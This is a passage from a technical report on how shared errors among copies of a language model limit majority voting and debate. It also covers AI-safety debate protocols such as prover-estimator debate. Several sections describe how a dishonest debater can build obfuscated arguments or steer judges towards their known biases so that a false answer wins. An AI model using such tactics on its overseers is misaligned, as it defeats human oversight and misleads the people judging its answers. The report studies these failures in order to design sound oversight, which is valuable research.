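The weakness arises because the same questions mislead every copy. Suppose instead that three different models each have the accuracy of the 80/20 mix, but their 30% sets of misleading questions don't overlap. On any question, at least two of the models each have an 80% chance of being right, so at least 60% of the answers in a large pool drawn equally from all three will be right on average. A majority vote of that pool approaches 100% accuracy, although no single model does better than 62% with one sample or 70% with many. Real models fall between this ideal and identical copies because they tend to find the same questions hard.

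### The effective number of votes

The standard way to measure how much information correlation removes comes from survey research. Interviewing five members of one household yields less information than interviewing five strangers, because people who live together resemble each other. The statistician Leslie Kish worked out how much less, and Bay and Yearick apply the result to repeated answers from a model.

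Score each of N answers 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let each be right with probability s, and let every pair of scores have correlation ρ. A single score has variance s(1 − s), and each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs adds a covariance of ρs(1 − s). Adding these up and dividing by N² gives the variance of the average score:

s(1 − s) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N.

The average of M independent scores has variance s(1 − s) / M. The two are equal when M is

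N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

This is the effective number of votes. As N grows, it approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

For copies that don't communicate, ρ is the variance of q across questions divided by s(1 − s), where q is the chance that a sample is right on a given question. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if the model has the same chance of success on every question. If the model is always right on some questions and always wrong on the rest, ρ is 1 and voting changes nothing.

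In the 80/20 mix, the variance of q is 0.0756 and s(1 − s) is 0.2356, so ρ is about 0.32. Five copies are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and ten are equivalent to 2.6. Adding more copies never raises this number above about 3.1.

This figure is only a rough guide to how accurate a vote will be. The formula describes how precisely an average is known, which is why Bay and Yearick use it for estimating a model's accuracy and treat choosing an answer separately. We learn about as much about the model's overall accuracy from a thousand answers to one question as from one answer to each of three questions. But whether a vote gets that one question right depends on whether the model answers it correctly more than half the time. For example, the 90/40 mix has a ρ of 0.25 and therefore a ceiling of four votes, which is higher than in the 80/20 mix, yet voting hurts accuracy in the 90/40 mix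 and helps it in the 80/20 mix.

Liu calculated how much the accuracy of a majority vote can vary when single-sample accuracy and ρ are fixed. If a single sample is right 62% of the time and ρ is 0.32, the accuracy of a vote among three samples is between 59% and 70%, and the limit for very many samples is between 30% and 94%. A simple example can produce both ends of the wider range. Suppose the model is always right on 30% of questions, always wrong on 6%, and right just over half the time on the remaining 64%. The accuracy of a large vote then approaches 94%. If the model is instead right just under half the time on that 64%, the results for single samples and pairs of samples hardly change, but the accuracy of a large vote approaches 30%.

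Liu also derived a test for whether a three-way vote is certain to improve on one sample. It uses two samples for each question in a set with known answers. Improvement is guaranteed if the samples disagree more than twice as often as they are both wrong. In the 80/20 mix they disagree on 32% of questions and are both wrong on 22%, so the test gives no guarantee, although the vote does improve on one sample in this case. The test needs correct answers, as does any estimate of ρ, so it can't be part of a procedure that works without labels.

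### When every debater holds the same evidence

So far the copies have answered alone. In a debate they also read each other's messages, which might supply what the individual copies lack. The limit that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derived for debaters with the same prompt follows from a more general proposition. Let Y be the correct answer, X_shared the material that every debater receives, X₁ to X_K the material that only one debater each receives, and H the full transcript of the debate. If the private material adds nothing about the answer,

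I(Y : X₁, …, X_K | X_shared) = 0,

then under any debate protocol

I(Y : H | X_shared) = 0.

An ideal reader therefore can't answer more accurately with the shared material and the transcript than with the shared material alone. Because each message depends only on what its sender has read and on random choices independent of the answer, the transcript is a processed version of the debaters' material, and processing can't add information about the answer.

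Copies with the same prompt have no private material, so they meet the condition. The knowledge in their weights also counts as shared, because every copy has the same weights. Two models trained on different data might each contain knowledge the other lacks. The proposition would then not limit what they could learn from each other, even if their prompts were identical.

Copies of one model can also become separate views if each receives different documents, just as a classifier for page text and one for link text differ in what they read. It may even take all the documents combined to work out the answer. In an example adapted from Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, three debaters each see one coin toss and are asked whether the number of heads is odd. Any one or two of them can do no better than guess, but all three together can work out the answer.

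Sajjadi Mohammadabadi accepts the obvious reply that real models have limited computation and are not ideal readers. The text of the treasure chest problem already determines the answer, 595, so an ideal reader would need neither a debate nor any intermediate steps. For a real model, communication may sometimes be a good use of extra computation, because checking a calculation can be much easier than finding it. If one copy finds the right method, the others may recognize it even though they failed to find it.

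The reply is stronger for mathematics than for facts. If a model has learned the wrong date for a battle, further computation gives it no new information with which to correct the date.

Even in mathematics, the computation used for debate could instead go to longer reasoning or more samples, and reading the debate's messages takes many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates that three rounds of debate among five copies use as many tokens as 15 + 40r independent samples, where r is the share of a single sample's tokens that the model writes rather than reads in the prompt. If r is 0.2, one debate uses as many tokens as 23 samples. The calculation doesn't establish which would give better answers, so experiments are needed to compare them.

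### Debate as a fair game

A theorem about how beliefs change from round to round approaches the matter from another direction. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, modelled each debater's belief as a tally with one number for each possible answer. The chance that the debater gives an answer is that answer's share of the total. After each round, the debater looks at the answers it can see, its own included, and adds one to the tally for each. (In the full model, the debater first draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with the tally as its parameters, and then draws an answer from those probabilities. The average chances are the same.)

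Suppose five copies begin with a tally of 3 for the correct answer and 2 for a wrong one, so each is right with probability 60%. On average, three answer correctly, so the expected new tally is 6 to 4, which is still 60%. A particular debate may raise the figure to 80% if all five answer correctly, or lower it to 40% if only one does, but these changes average out across debates.

Choi and colleagues proved that this holds under a symmetry condition. Let p be a debater's belief in the correct answer, S the total of its tally and n the number of answers it reads. The condition is that p equals the average belief of the debaters it reads. The expected number of correct answers among the n is then np, and the debater's expected belief after the round is

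(pS + np) / (S + n) = p.

A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value always equals its current value, such as a gambler's wealth in a fair game. Under the theorem, each debater's expected correctness is the same at the end of the debate as at the start. Each round adds to the tally, so later answers change it less, and the debaters become more settled in their beliefs without becoming more accurate on average.

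The condition holds for copies that all read each other, as in Du and colleagues' setup. It also holds if each debater reads only its own previous answer, so in this model a copy gains nothing by reconsidering alone. It can fail when debaters read only some of the others. In a ring of four where each debater reads its two neighbours, three may hold a belief of 40% after the first round while the fourth, which saw no correct answer, holds 20% and can expect to improve. Choi and colleagues extended the result to debaters who start with different beliefs but all read each other. If their tallies have equal totals, individual beliefs may rise or fall, but the group's combined belief is still a martingale, with the weaker debaters' expected gains equal to the better debaters' expected losses.

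The theorem concerns the accuracy of individual debaters, so a vote could still be more accurate than one debater. Choi and colleagues proved separately that a vote of independent answers becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. This proof assumes that the model's most likely answer is correct, which holds for 70% of the questions in the 80/20 mix but only 40% in the 90/40 mix. Together, the theorem and this proof suggest that most of the benefit attributed to debate comes from the votes cast before it begins.

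Choi and colleagues described accuracy as essentially flat over five rounds of debate. Most of their results fit this, but on formal logic problems the average accuracy of five copies of a Qwen model fell from 49% to 40%, which their model of debate doesn't predict.

The tally also leaves out the content of the messages. In the treasure chest debate, one copy corrected its figure for the rubies because another had shown how to get it. In the tally model, a correct calculation carries the same weight as a bare guess. The theorem therefore describes what happens when debaters count opinions, but people who favour debate expect it to do more than that.

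### Assumptions that let debate improve on its first answers

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, added the missing judgement to the model. After reading the messages, each debater criticizes them privately and adds a fixed number m of extra points to its tally, divided among the answers as the critique suggests. Let δ be the expected number of points that go to the correct answer, minus the mp points it would get if the critique only repeated the existing belief. Under the same symmetry condition, and with every answer the debater reads counting as one point, the expected belief in the correct answer rises in each round by

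δ / (S + m + n).

Suppose the five copies split 3 to 2 for the correct answer and each critique distributes two points. A neutral critique would give the correct answer 1.2 of them. If the critique gives it 1.6, δ is the difference, 0.4, and the belief rises from 60% to 63.3%. If δ stays the same, the next two rounds add only 2.1 and 1.5 percentage points, because the tally keeps growing. Liu and colleagues proved that the guaranteed total gain grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

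The theorem shows that debate helps if critique favours the truth. Whether critique between copies does so may depend on the question. Another copy can easily spot a muddled calculation. On a misleading question, however, the critic shares the debater's false belief, so δ may well be negative, and debate would then lower belief in the correct answer. Liu and colleagues use the analysis to motivate a training method that improves critique, but that method rewards the model for matching known correct answers, so it still needs them.

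Weighting answers by confidence can have a similar effect. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had each debater report its confidence from 0 to 10 and the others weight its answer accordingly. They proved that if more confident answers are more likely to be correct, the expected belief in the correct answer rises over the rounds. If correct answers in the five-copy example receive a weight of 1.2 and wrong ones 0.8, the expected belief after one round is about 64% instead of 60%.

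Weighting answers by confidence helps only if copies are more confident in right answers than in wrong answers to the same question. If all copies are confident on easy questions and hesitant on hard ones, their confidence tracks accuracy across questions, but all answers to any one question get the same weight and the expected belief does not change. Copies that share a false belief may also all be confident in it. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that language models are often overconfident, and they trained their debaters to report better-calibrated confidence, again using rewards that depend on known answers.

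They also proposed starting the debate from more varied answers, by sampling ten and picking five that include as many different ones as possible. This raises the chance that the correct answer is present at the start, but doesn't change how beliefs move afterwards. For one of their two models, the share of questions with at least one correct starting answer rose from 79% to 91%. Their proof that this makes success more likely assumes that success never becomes less likely as the number of distinct answers grows. That is plausible when the correct answer is rare. But when eight of the ten samples are correct, picking for variety ensures that a wrong answer enters the debate, and may give that answer more weight than it had among the samples.

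Hu and colleagues (2025) offer a more hopeful theory of debate than the martingale theorem. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) summarizes their work, which treats debate as a search for a hidden concept behind the question. In this theory, if the debaters' responses are independent given that concept, and at least one debater starts with a response that fits the true concept better than any other, debate can amplify that response and, under some further conditions, beat a majority vote.

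Yoa and colleagues reconcile the two theories by applying them to different situations. Debate is neutral on average when the debaters are symmetrical, but it can be corrective when one of them has a clearly informative response. They therefore propose that a single leader answer first and consult others only when it is uncertain. This breaks the symmetry condition, so the proof that accuracy stays flat no longer applies. To prove that accuracy improves, they further assume that the leader will encounter a correct response often enough, that such a response will help, and that consultation will otherwise do no harm.

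The optimistic theory also assumes that responses are independent given the concept, so each response that fits a concept counts as fresh evidence for it. If five copies misread a question in the same way because of their shared training, a debater that reasons like this will count one mistake as five separate observations and become more confident in the wrong concept.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi offers a simpler model in which accuracy can rise or fall. In each round, a wrong debater becomes right with probability a, and a right debater becomes wrong with probability b, whatever the others answer. Accuracy then moves towards a / (a + b). If a is 30% and b is 10%, this is 75%, so a debater who starts at 62% rises to 67% after one round, while one who starts at 80% falls to 78%. The same switching rates can therefore improve a weak model's accuracy and reduce a strong model's. Real debaters are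 unlikely to have constant rates, since a debater facing four opponents is under more pressure than one facing a single opponent. If the rates are instead proportional to the share of opponents on the other side, and equally strong in both directions, average accuracy stays flat, as in the martingale theorem.

### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

Once copies read each other's messages, their answers are no longer independent, even for a fixed question. This correlation builds up during the debate and adds to the correlation from their shared weak points.

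Sajjadi Mohammadabadi analysed the extreme case of pure imitation, in which each debater in each round either keeps its answer or copies that of a randomly chosen peer. The debaters' average accuracy doesn't change, but they eventually all agree, and the answer they agree on is right exactly as often as a single sample. If five debaters each copy a peer half the time, their effective number of votes on a given question falls from 5 at the start to 3.0 in the second round, 2.2 in the third and 1.6 in the fifth.

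In the 80/20 mix, a vote of five copies before any discussion is right on 68% of questions. After enough imitation, accuracy falls to 62%, which erases everything the vote gained. In the 90/40 mix, the same mechanism helps slightly, raising accuracy from 59% to 60%, because unanimity restores some of the lucky correct answers that voting removed.

Liu and colleagues use this loss of diversity and the gains from critique to explain why debates often improve for a round or two and then get worse. The gains shrink each round as the debaters become less willing to change their beliefs. The debaters also read more of the same text, so their answers become more alike and the vote combines less independent information. The following invented figures show how the two effects can combine for five debaters on one yes-or-no question. They assume that with probability ρ all five give a common answer,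 and that otherwise they answer independently.

| Round | Each debater right | Correlation ρ | Effective votes | Two debaters agree | Vote right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0 | 5.0 | 52% | 68% |
| 2 | 66% | 0.2 | 2.8 | 64% | 76% |
| 3 | 68% | 0.5 | 1.7 | 78% | 74% |
| 4 | 69% | 0.8 | 1.2 | 91% | 72% |

Individual debaters improve in every round, but the vote is best in the second. It would peak later if the correlation between debaters grew more slowly. After twelve rounds, the copies that Batra and colleagues ran were together worth barely more than one vote, so the correlation can become almost complete. Debaters can't use agreement to decide when to stop, because agreement keeps rising both while the vote improves and after the vote starts to decline.

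## What judged debate assumes instead of independence

In judged debate, the second copy of the model acts as an opponent rather than a second opinion. Even if both copies would give the same wrong answer separately, the debate gives them opposite goals, so one of them has an incentive to look for the mistake.

As in the previous section, a debate between copies can't give an ideal reader any information that the question and their shared weights don't already contain. But a human judge isn't an ideal reader and doesn't have the model's knowledge. The debate only has to let the judge check work they couldn't have done alone.

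### Why equal opponents might reveal the truth

Irving and colleagues made the game zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses. A debater that makes a false statement gives its opponent a chance to win by exposing it. If exposure is likely, the best strategy is to start with an answer that has no such weakness. They hoped that at equilibrium, when neither side can gain by changing its strategy, both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as possible.

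Self-play ensures that the side attacking a false answer has every skill used to defend it. But equal skill alone doesn't favour the truth, because if lies were easier to defend than to refute, the same training would make models better at lying. The argument therefore depends on the claim that lies are easier to refute.

The game of Go shows how a weak judge can still be useful. A beginner can't tell whether a professional's move is good but can count the score at the end. A game follows only one of many possible sequences of moves, but its result is evidence about the opening move because each player was looking for the most damaging reply. A debate likewise follows one line of argument, and a debater that abandons its line loses.

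Irving and colleagues made the idea precise with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Without debaters, H can answer only the problems in the class P. If one debater supplies a proof x for H to check, H can handle the class NP. An opponent who may reply with any y extends this to questions of the form

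there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts.

Here q is the question. Each additional round adds another "there is" or "for every". Irving and colleagues proved that if the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, then for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play gives the correct answer. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if doing so takes exponential time.

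One of their examples is counting prime numbers. There are six primes below 16, but suppose the first debater claims seven. It must then say how many lie in each half of the range. It correctly gives four for the numbers below 8, so it has to claim three for 8 to 15, where there are only two. The opponent picks that half. The first debater now claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and the opponent picks 12 to 15. Two more divisions leave the first debater claiming that 15 is prime. The judge only has to do a few additions and test that one number. For a range of 2ⁿ numbers, the debate takes n divisions.

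The judge may not have to read the whole debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved that the number of bits a judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. If a circuit of s logic gates can compute the answer, log s + 3 bits are enough, or about 23 bits for a circuit with a million gates.

These theorems assume debaters with unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting example, the opponent can pick the right half only if it knows how many primes each half contains, and for numbers with hundreds of digits no known method can count them in a reasonable time. Irving and colleagues presented the result as an analogy and didn't expect real models to reach all of PSPACE. The result does show that, in principle, a weak judge need not limit the method.

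### What has to take the place of independence

Co-training needs views whose errors don't coincide too often. A judged debate can do without this if the opponent can find the flaw in a wrong answer and is rewarded for pointing it out, and if the judge can recognize the flaw. The judge must also reject false objections, because a debater rewarded for winning has just as much reason to attack a correct answer.

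An invented example shows how these abilities differ from error correlation. In the 80/20 mix, 62 of every 100 answers are right. Suppose an opponent attacks each answer and defeats 70% of the wrong ones, but also 10% of the right ones because the judge makes mistakes. About 56 right answers and 11 wrong ones survive, so 83% of the surviving answers are right. If the opponent defeats only 20% of the wrong answers, about 30 of them survive, and only 65% of the surviving answers are right. The correlation between the copies' original answers is the same in both cases.

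A copy may therefore answer a misleading question wrongly but still find the error when its task is to attack that answer. This is more likely for a muddled calculation than for a wrong date that both copies learned, since the opponent could deny the date but would have nothing to show the judge. A source that the debaters can quote but not alter would help. Irving and colleagues note that nobody can usefully debate the result of a coin toss that is never revealed.

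The complexity results share this limit, because they treat the AI's advantage over the judge as computational. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that the advantage probably lies less in computation than in the ability to learn facts that people haven't learned, and that a theory of oversight should therefore centre on learning. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), similarly distinguished what a model works out step by step from what it picks up by generalizing from data. Debate mainly tests the step-by-step kind.

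Barnes and Christiano also proposed a use for copies that works only if they are identical. In their trials with human debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning helped their case. For AI debaters, they proposed saving a copy of the debater when it makes a statement. The opponent can question this copy later, and the copy has no information about which part of the argument is now in dispute. If its explanation contradicts the debater's current one, the opponent can show the judge the inconsistency. A different model couldn't replace the copy, because it might have meant something else by the same statement.

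### When neither copy can find the flaw

Equal ability becomes a problem when a flaw is too hard for either debater to find. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, so they don't share a false belief about the answer. But the argument has many steps, only a few are wrong, and neither debater knows which.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Fast tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. The honest debater runs such a test and offers a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater maintains that the number is prime. It picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. One of these claims must be false. But an opponent who could reliably identify the false one could also factor RSA-2048,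 and no known method can do that in practice.

If the opponent guesses, the dishonest debater divides the chosen range again and makes the same kind of claim about each part. The smaller prime factor is below 2¹⁰²⁴, so the debate would need roughly a thousand halvings to reach a single number. Guessing would almost certainly lead to a number that isn't a factor. The judge would check it, find the dishonest debater's last statement true, and declare that debater the winner.

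The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, claiming that it must contain an error without knowing where. The judge then has two long arguments, and each debater says the other's has a flaw they can't locate. Every step of the honest argument would pass a check, but so would nearly every step of the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think this case would defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain that checking a proof about primality tests is much easier than factoring. If nobody has found an error in the proof, that is good evidence that it has none. They were more worried by ordinary physics questions. For questions about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string, they built dishonest arguments that they couldn't distinguish from honest ones.

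Their recipe starts with an answer that may be false. The debater looks for a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It asserts the subclaim as support for the answer, then repeats the procedure. If the answer is wrong and the subclaims are independent of one another, the chance that ten of them are all true is about one in a thousand. The debater has then almost certainly asserted something false but doesn't know which subclaim it is, so it has no hidden knowledge for the opponent to uncover.

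Honest arguments can be long and fragile too. Barnes and Christiano gave examples of honest argument trees that had around 30 points with less than half of the tree written out. To side with the honest debater, the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure about a single point. If 30 independent points each have a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 74%.

These trials changed Barnes and Christiano's view of what debate could achieve. A strong debater with unlimited computation can navigate an exponentially large argument. They concluded that when computation is limited, we can trust debate's results only for a much smaller class of problems, called MA, whose answers have short proofs that a fast randomized algorithm can check.

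One response is to require debaters to write out the whole argument, with every step at a level the judge can follow. Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2024, does this and lets an honest debater with limited computing power win. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the written argument can be too long for the AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short. Debaters then have to divide the argument into parts and examine only some of them, which brings the problem back.

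### How prover-estimator debate works

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), one debater, the prover, answers the question and breaks its argument into subclaims. Its opponent, the estimator, only says how likely each subclaim is to be true and no longer has to find the flaw.

1. The prover states an answer, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim in question is true. The prover receives a small reward that is larger, on average, the more closely this probability matches its answer.
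2. The prover bets that the estimate is too high or too low, or declines to bet. It then lists subclaims and a rule for deciding the main claim from them.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other. A trusted random draw marks each subclaim true or false according to these probabilities, and the rule turns the marks into a result for the main claim. If this result differs from the earlier estimate in the direction the prover bet on, the prover gains the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses it.
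4. The prover chooses one subclaim, which becomes the main claim of the next round.
5. In the last round, the human judge's decision replaces the random draw. The stakes rise from round to round, so a late win outweighs all earlier losses.

An estimator that gives a true claim too low a probability eventually has to contradict either itself or the judge. Suppose a true claim depends on two true subclaims, and the estimator dishonestly gives the main claim a probability of 20%. If it then rates each subclaim at 90% and treats them as independent, the implied probability of the main claim is 81%, and the prover, who bet that 20% was too low, gains 0.61 on average. The estimator can avoid this by rating each subclaim at about 45%, since 0.45 × 0.45 is about 0.20. But the prover can then take one subclaim to the judge, who confirms it, and gain 0.55 at higher stakes.

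Now suppose the prover is dishonest and offers an argument with 100 subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. The estimator gives the main claim a probability of zero and states that one subclaim is false, with each equally likely to be the false one, so each has a 99% chance of being true. These estimates are consistent, so the prover gains nothing from the comparison between rounds. It also gains nothing on average by taking a subclaim to the judge and betting that 99% is too low. Because it doesn't know which subclaim is false, it wins 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other.

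### Why the estimator needs no independent mind

The proof must show that a suitable estimator exists for any strategy the prover might adopt. It starts with an estimator that assigns every combination of answers the same probability. If some test distinguishes these estimates from the true answers, the proof adjusts the probabilities in the direction the test indicates, and repeats this until no such test remains. The tests consist of calls to the prover's own class of strategies plus some simple arithmetic. The number of adjustments is limited, so the finished estimator is a fairly small program that repeatedly calls functions the prover could also use.

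The estimator thus needs no knowledge or skill that the prover lacks. It doesn't have to be right about every subclaim, only to give probabilities that the prover can't tell from the truth on average. Identical learners are the worst case for co-training, but in this debate a close match in ability helps, because a prover with skills that the estimator lacks might find and exploit errors in the estimates.

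A false belief shared by both sides also lowers the prover's reward, provided that the final judge knows it is false. In the 80/20 mix, the prover is right 62% of the time. The estimator from the proof predicts this rate, since its probabilities match how often such answers turn out to be right. The prover's average payoff is then at most 62% of the payoff for always being right, plus a small margin. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers could use the average payoff to check whether training has worked. This would be more informative than counting how often two copies agree, but it requires an estimator close to the best possible one, because a dishonest prover can also earn a high payoff against a poor estimator.

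The proof doesn't provide a way to build the estimator, because each adjustment requires the true answers, which could take exponential time to compute. The estimator's size is another difficulty. In the first version of the proof, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras released in June 2025, it grows with 2²ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 16 for two subclaims and more than a million for ten. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, asks researchers to remove such factors or show that they are unavoidable. It also asks for natural assumptions under which a polynomial-time construction would be possible.

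### What the correctness result requires

The argument so far shows only that dishonesty receives little reward. Training will favour correct answers only if honesty receives more, which requires further assumptions.

The prover must be able to settle every subclaim in its argument, which is harder than answering the original question. An expert may recognize the right answer from long experience without being able to settle each small question a layperson would need settled. Barnes and Christiano thought experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they could write out an argument that would justify the same confidence in a layperson.

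The argument must also be stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the subclaims can't greatly change the probability of the conclusion. Suppose all 100 subclaims in the earlier example are true, but a dishonest estimator again gives a probability of zero for the main claim and 99% for each subclaim. Its estimate for the main claim is completely wrong, but its estimate for each subclaim is off by only one percentage point, so an honest prover has very little error to point out.

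The protocol can't distinguish this true argument from the false one, so it rejects both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore describe stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety. A prover needs only one stable argument for its answer, and training should encourage it to look for one. But for some questions there may be none that it can find. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are short or robust enough, and rejecting the arguments that fall short doesn't solve that problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a protocol that is simpler to run and analyse but covers exactly the same class of stable problems.

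Finally, the judge's decision in the last round must be reliable, because the rest of the protocol only compares estimates with each other. Even reliable decisions on single points may not be enough. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a prover that defines the same term differently in two subclaims. A judge who sees only the last subclaim won't notice. Questioning a saved copy of the prover could expose the trick, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include that step.

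### How independence came back, and how a correction removed it

The June 2025 version offered a way to obtain stable arguments that relied on independence, this time between pieces of evidence. For every point the judge would have to decide, it requires several other questions whose answers bear on that point. Each answer must be very likely to match the truth, whatever the other answers are. A majority vote over the answers then settles the point. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proved that, with enough such evidence at every point, a stable argument always exists. The method goes back to John von Neumann's work in the 1950s on building reliable machines from unreliable parts.

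They also stated that nobody can verify this independence by questioning the judge. Verifying it requires other knowledge, such as how the evidence was produced. The protocol therefore did not need independent debaters, but it still needed independent evidence and had no way to test for it.

Three new authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found an error in the main theorem and fixed it in the July 2026 revision. The error came from the definition of stability, which originally covered only cases where each subclaim's probability of error stayed small whatever the other subclaims turned out to be. This excludes shared failures, because if a single cause makes all the subclaims fail together, the next is certain to fail once the first has failed. But an estimator can assign probabilities of this kind.

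The corrected definition limits only each subclaim's overall probability of error and allows the errors to be related in any way. An argument is stable with factor ρ if, whenever each subclaim's probability is off by at most ε, the conclusion's probability is off by at most ρε. (This ρ is not the error correlation from earlier sections.) The paper no longer includes the theorem about independent evidence. An appendix instead relates stability to block sensitivity, a standard measure of how many separate groups of inputs could each change a result if every input in the group flipped.

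### Eleven pieces of evidence

A small example shows how the two definitions differ. Suppose a majority vote over eleven pieces of evidence decides a point, and each piece is wrong 10% of the time. The vote is wrong when at least six pieces are wrong.

| How the errors occur | One piece wrong | Two given pieces both wrong | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10% | 1% | 0.03% |
| All eleven together | 10% | 10% | 10% |
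| Six at a time, chosen at random | 10% | 5% | 18.3% |

If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong about once in 3,400 cases. If all eleven pieces rely on the same mistaken source, they are wrong together, and the vote is no more reliable than a single piece.

The vote can be worse still, because a wrong majority needs only six errors. On average 1.1 of the eleven pieces are wrong, so the majority can be wrong in at most 1.1 / 6 = 18.3% of cases. It reaches this limit if exactly six pieces, chosen at random, are wrong in 18.3% of cases and none are wrong in the rest. Under the corrected definition, the vote has a ρ of 11/6.

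The original definition would have counted only patterns in which the majority fails at most 0.03% of the time. The corrected one has to allow for a failure rate of 18.3%, so its guarantee still holds when failures are shared, but it is much weaker. Extra evidence no longer helps against the worst pattern of errors. For a majority of n pieces, with n odd, ρ is 2n / (n + 1), which is 1 for a single piece, 1.5 for three and almost 2 for 101, so a large vote can be wrong almost twice as often as a single piece.

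The errors can also grow as an argument gets deeper. If an argument has three levels of eleven-piece votes and each piece at the bottom is wrong 1% of the time, the conclusion could be wrong 6.2% of the time. Arguments in which every step must hold are the hardest to protect. If the conclusion at each level requires all eleven pieces to be right, ρ is 11, and the error could reach 11% after one level and 100% after two.

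### Why checking single items can't reveal a shared failure

In all three rows of the table, each piece of evidence is wrong 10% of the time. A judge who checks one piece from each of a thousand arguments will find about a hundred errors, whichever row applies. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a blog post about the 2025 version, makes this point with a hidden blind spot that causes all the evidence to fail at once. It also notes that a dishonest prover can choose which pieces share a weakness, while the judge doesn't know where to look. The post calls its blind spot the worst case, but a majority vote can do worse when the evidence fails in groups of six.

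The judge would see a difference only by checking at least two pieces from the same argument and repeating this over many arguments. Among a thousand pairs, both pieces would be wrong in about 10 if errors were independent and in about 100 if all eleven pieces failed together. Prover-estimator debate doesn't collect this information, because each debate follows one path and ends with one decision by the judge.

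An audit of past debates could collect it, as the blog post suggests, although a dishonest prover might behave well until it had a good record. Testing pairs is also limited, because errors can be unrelated in pairs and still coincide in larger groups. Even if every pair of pieces passed a perfect test of independence, a standard statistical inequality would guarantee only that the majority of eleven is wrong at most about 4% of the time, which is far above 0.03%.

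UK AISI's agenda lists "Independence of Evidence" as a separate open problem. UK AISI is concerned that an AI could make people overconfident by offering many pieces of evidence that look separate but come from one source. The open questions are how to recognize independence in practice in fields such as engineering and mathematics, and whether weaker notions would be enough. The agenda still refers to the 2025 definitions. The corrected theorem no longer requires answers to these questions, but people still need them if they add up evidence from one model or several similar ones.

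UK AISI also asks whether debate could settle questions about independence. For instance, two debaters might argue over whether two studies used the same data, and a judge could check. But the evidence in that debate might also have a common source, so at some point the judge would need knowledge from outside the debate.

### Errors that judges share

Human judges can share errors too. UK AISI warns that people's biases are highly correlated across judges and over time, so adding judges or asking the same judges again will not reliably remove them.

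Buhl and colleagues expect judges' random mistakes to average out during training. If a judge decides each point correctly 90% of the time and errs at random, true answers still win nine debates out of ten on every topic, so the debaters learn to give them. If the judge is instead always wrong on one topic in ten and right on the rest, its average accuracy is still 90%, but the debaters learn to give false answers on that topic. These errors may also affect debates on other topics, because the prover chooses which subclaims to raise and which one to pursue, so it can steer a debate towards points that judges reliably get wrong.

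Training usually requires far more judgements than people can make, so a model that imitates human judges would make most of them. Buhl and colleagues therefore require evidence on how far people's judgements depart systematically from the truth and how far the model's depart from theirs. Trial debates on questions with known answers can provide some of this evidence. In mathematics, for example, researchers can compare judgements with proofs, but judges who do well there may have other biases on questions nobody can verify.

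Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of their plan to secure. They suggest better tools for judges, careful selection of judges, and rules that let a debater block types of claim that people tend to get wrong. UK AISI lists such a rule as an unsolved problem for prover-estimator debate. The estimator would need a way to stop the prover from asking the judge questions that exploit a known human bias.

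## Measurements of how often models make the same mistakes

Most of the correlations so far in this report came from invented examples. To measure real ones, researchers give many models the same questions, mark the answers against a key and compare the mistakes. The results depend partly on whether they count every question that two models both get wrong, or only those where both give the same wrong answer.

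### What each measure corrects for

Counting how often two models give the same answer is a misleading measure of shared mistakes, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. Two models that are each 90% accurate and make errors independently agree on at least 81% of questions.

The 60% figure from Kim and colleagues avoids this problem because it measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Wrong answers picked at random would match one third of the time on questions with four options, but only one ninth of the time on questions with ten. This measure shows whether the models tend to make the same mistakes, but not how often they fail together. Two models that are both wrong on only one question in a thousand could still have a rate of 100%.

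Error correlation does pick up joint failures, but it treats two different wrong answers as the same failure.

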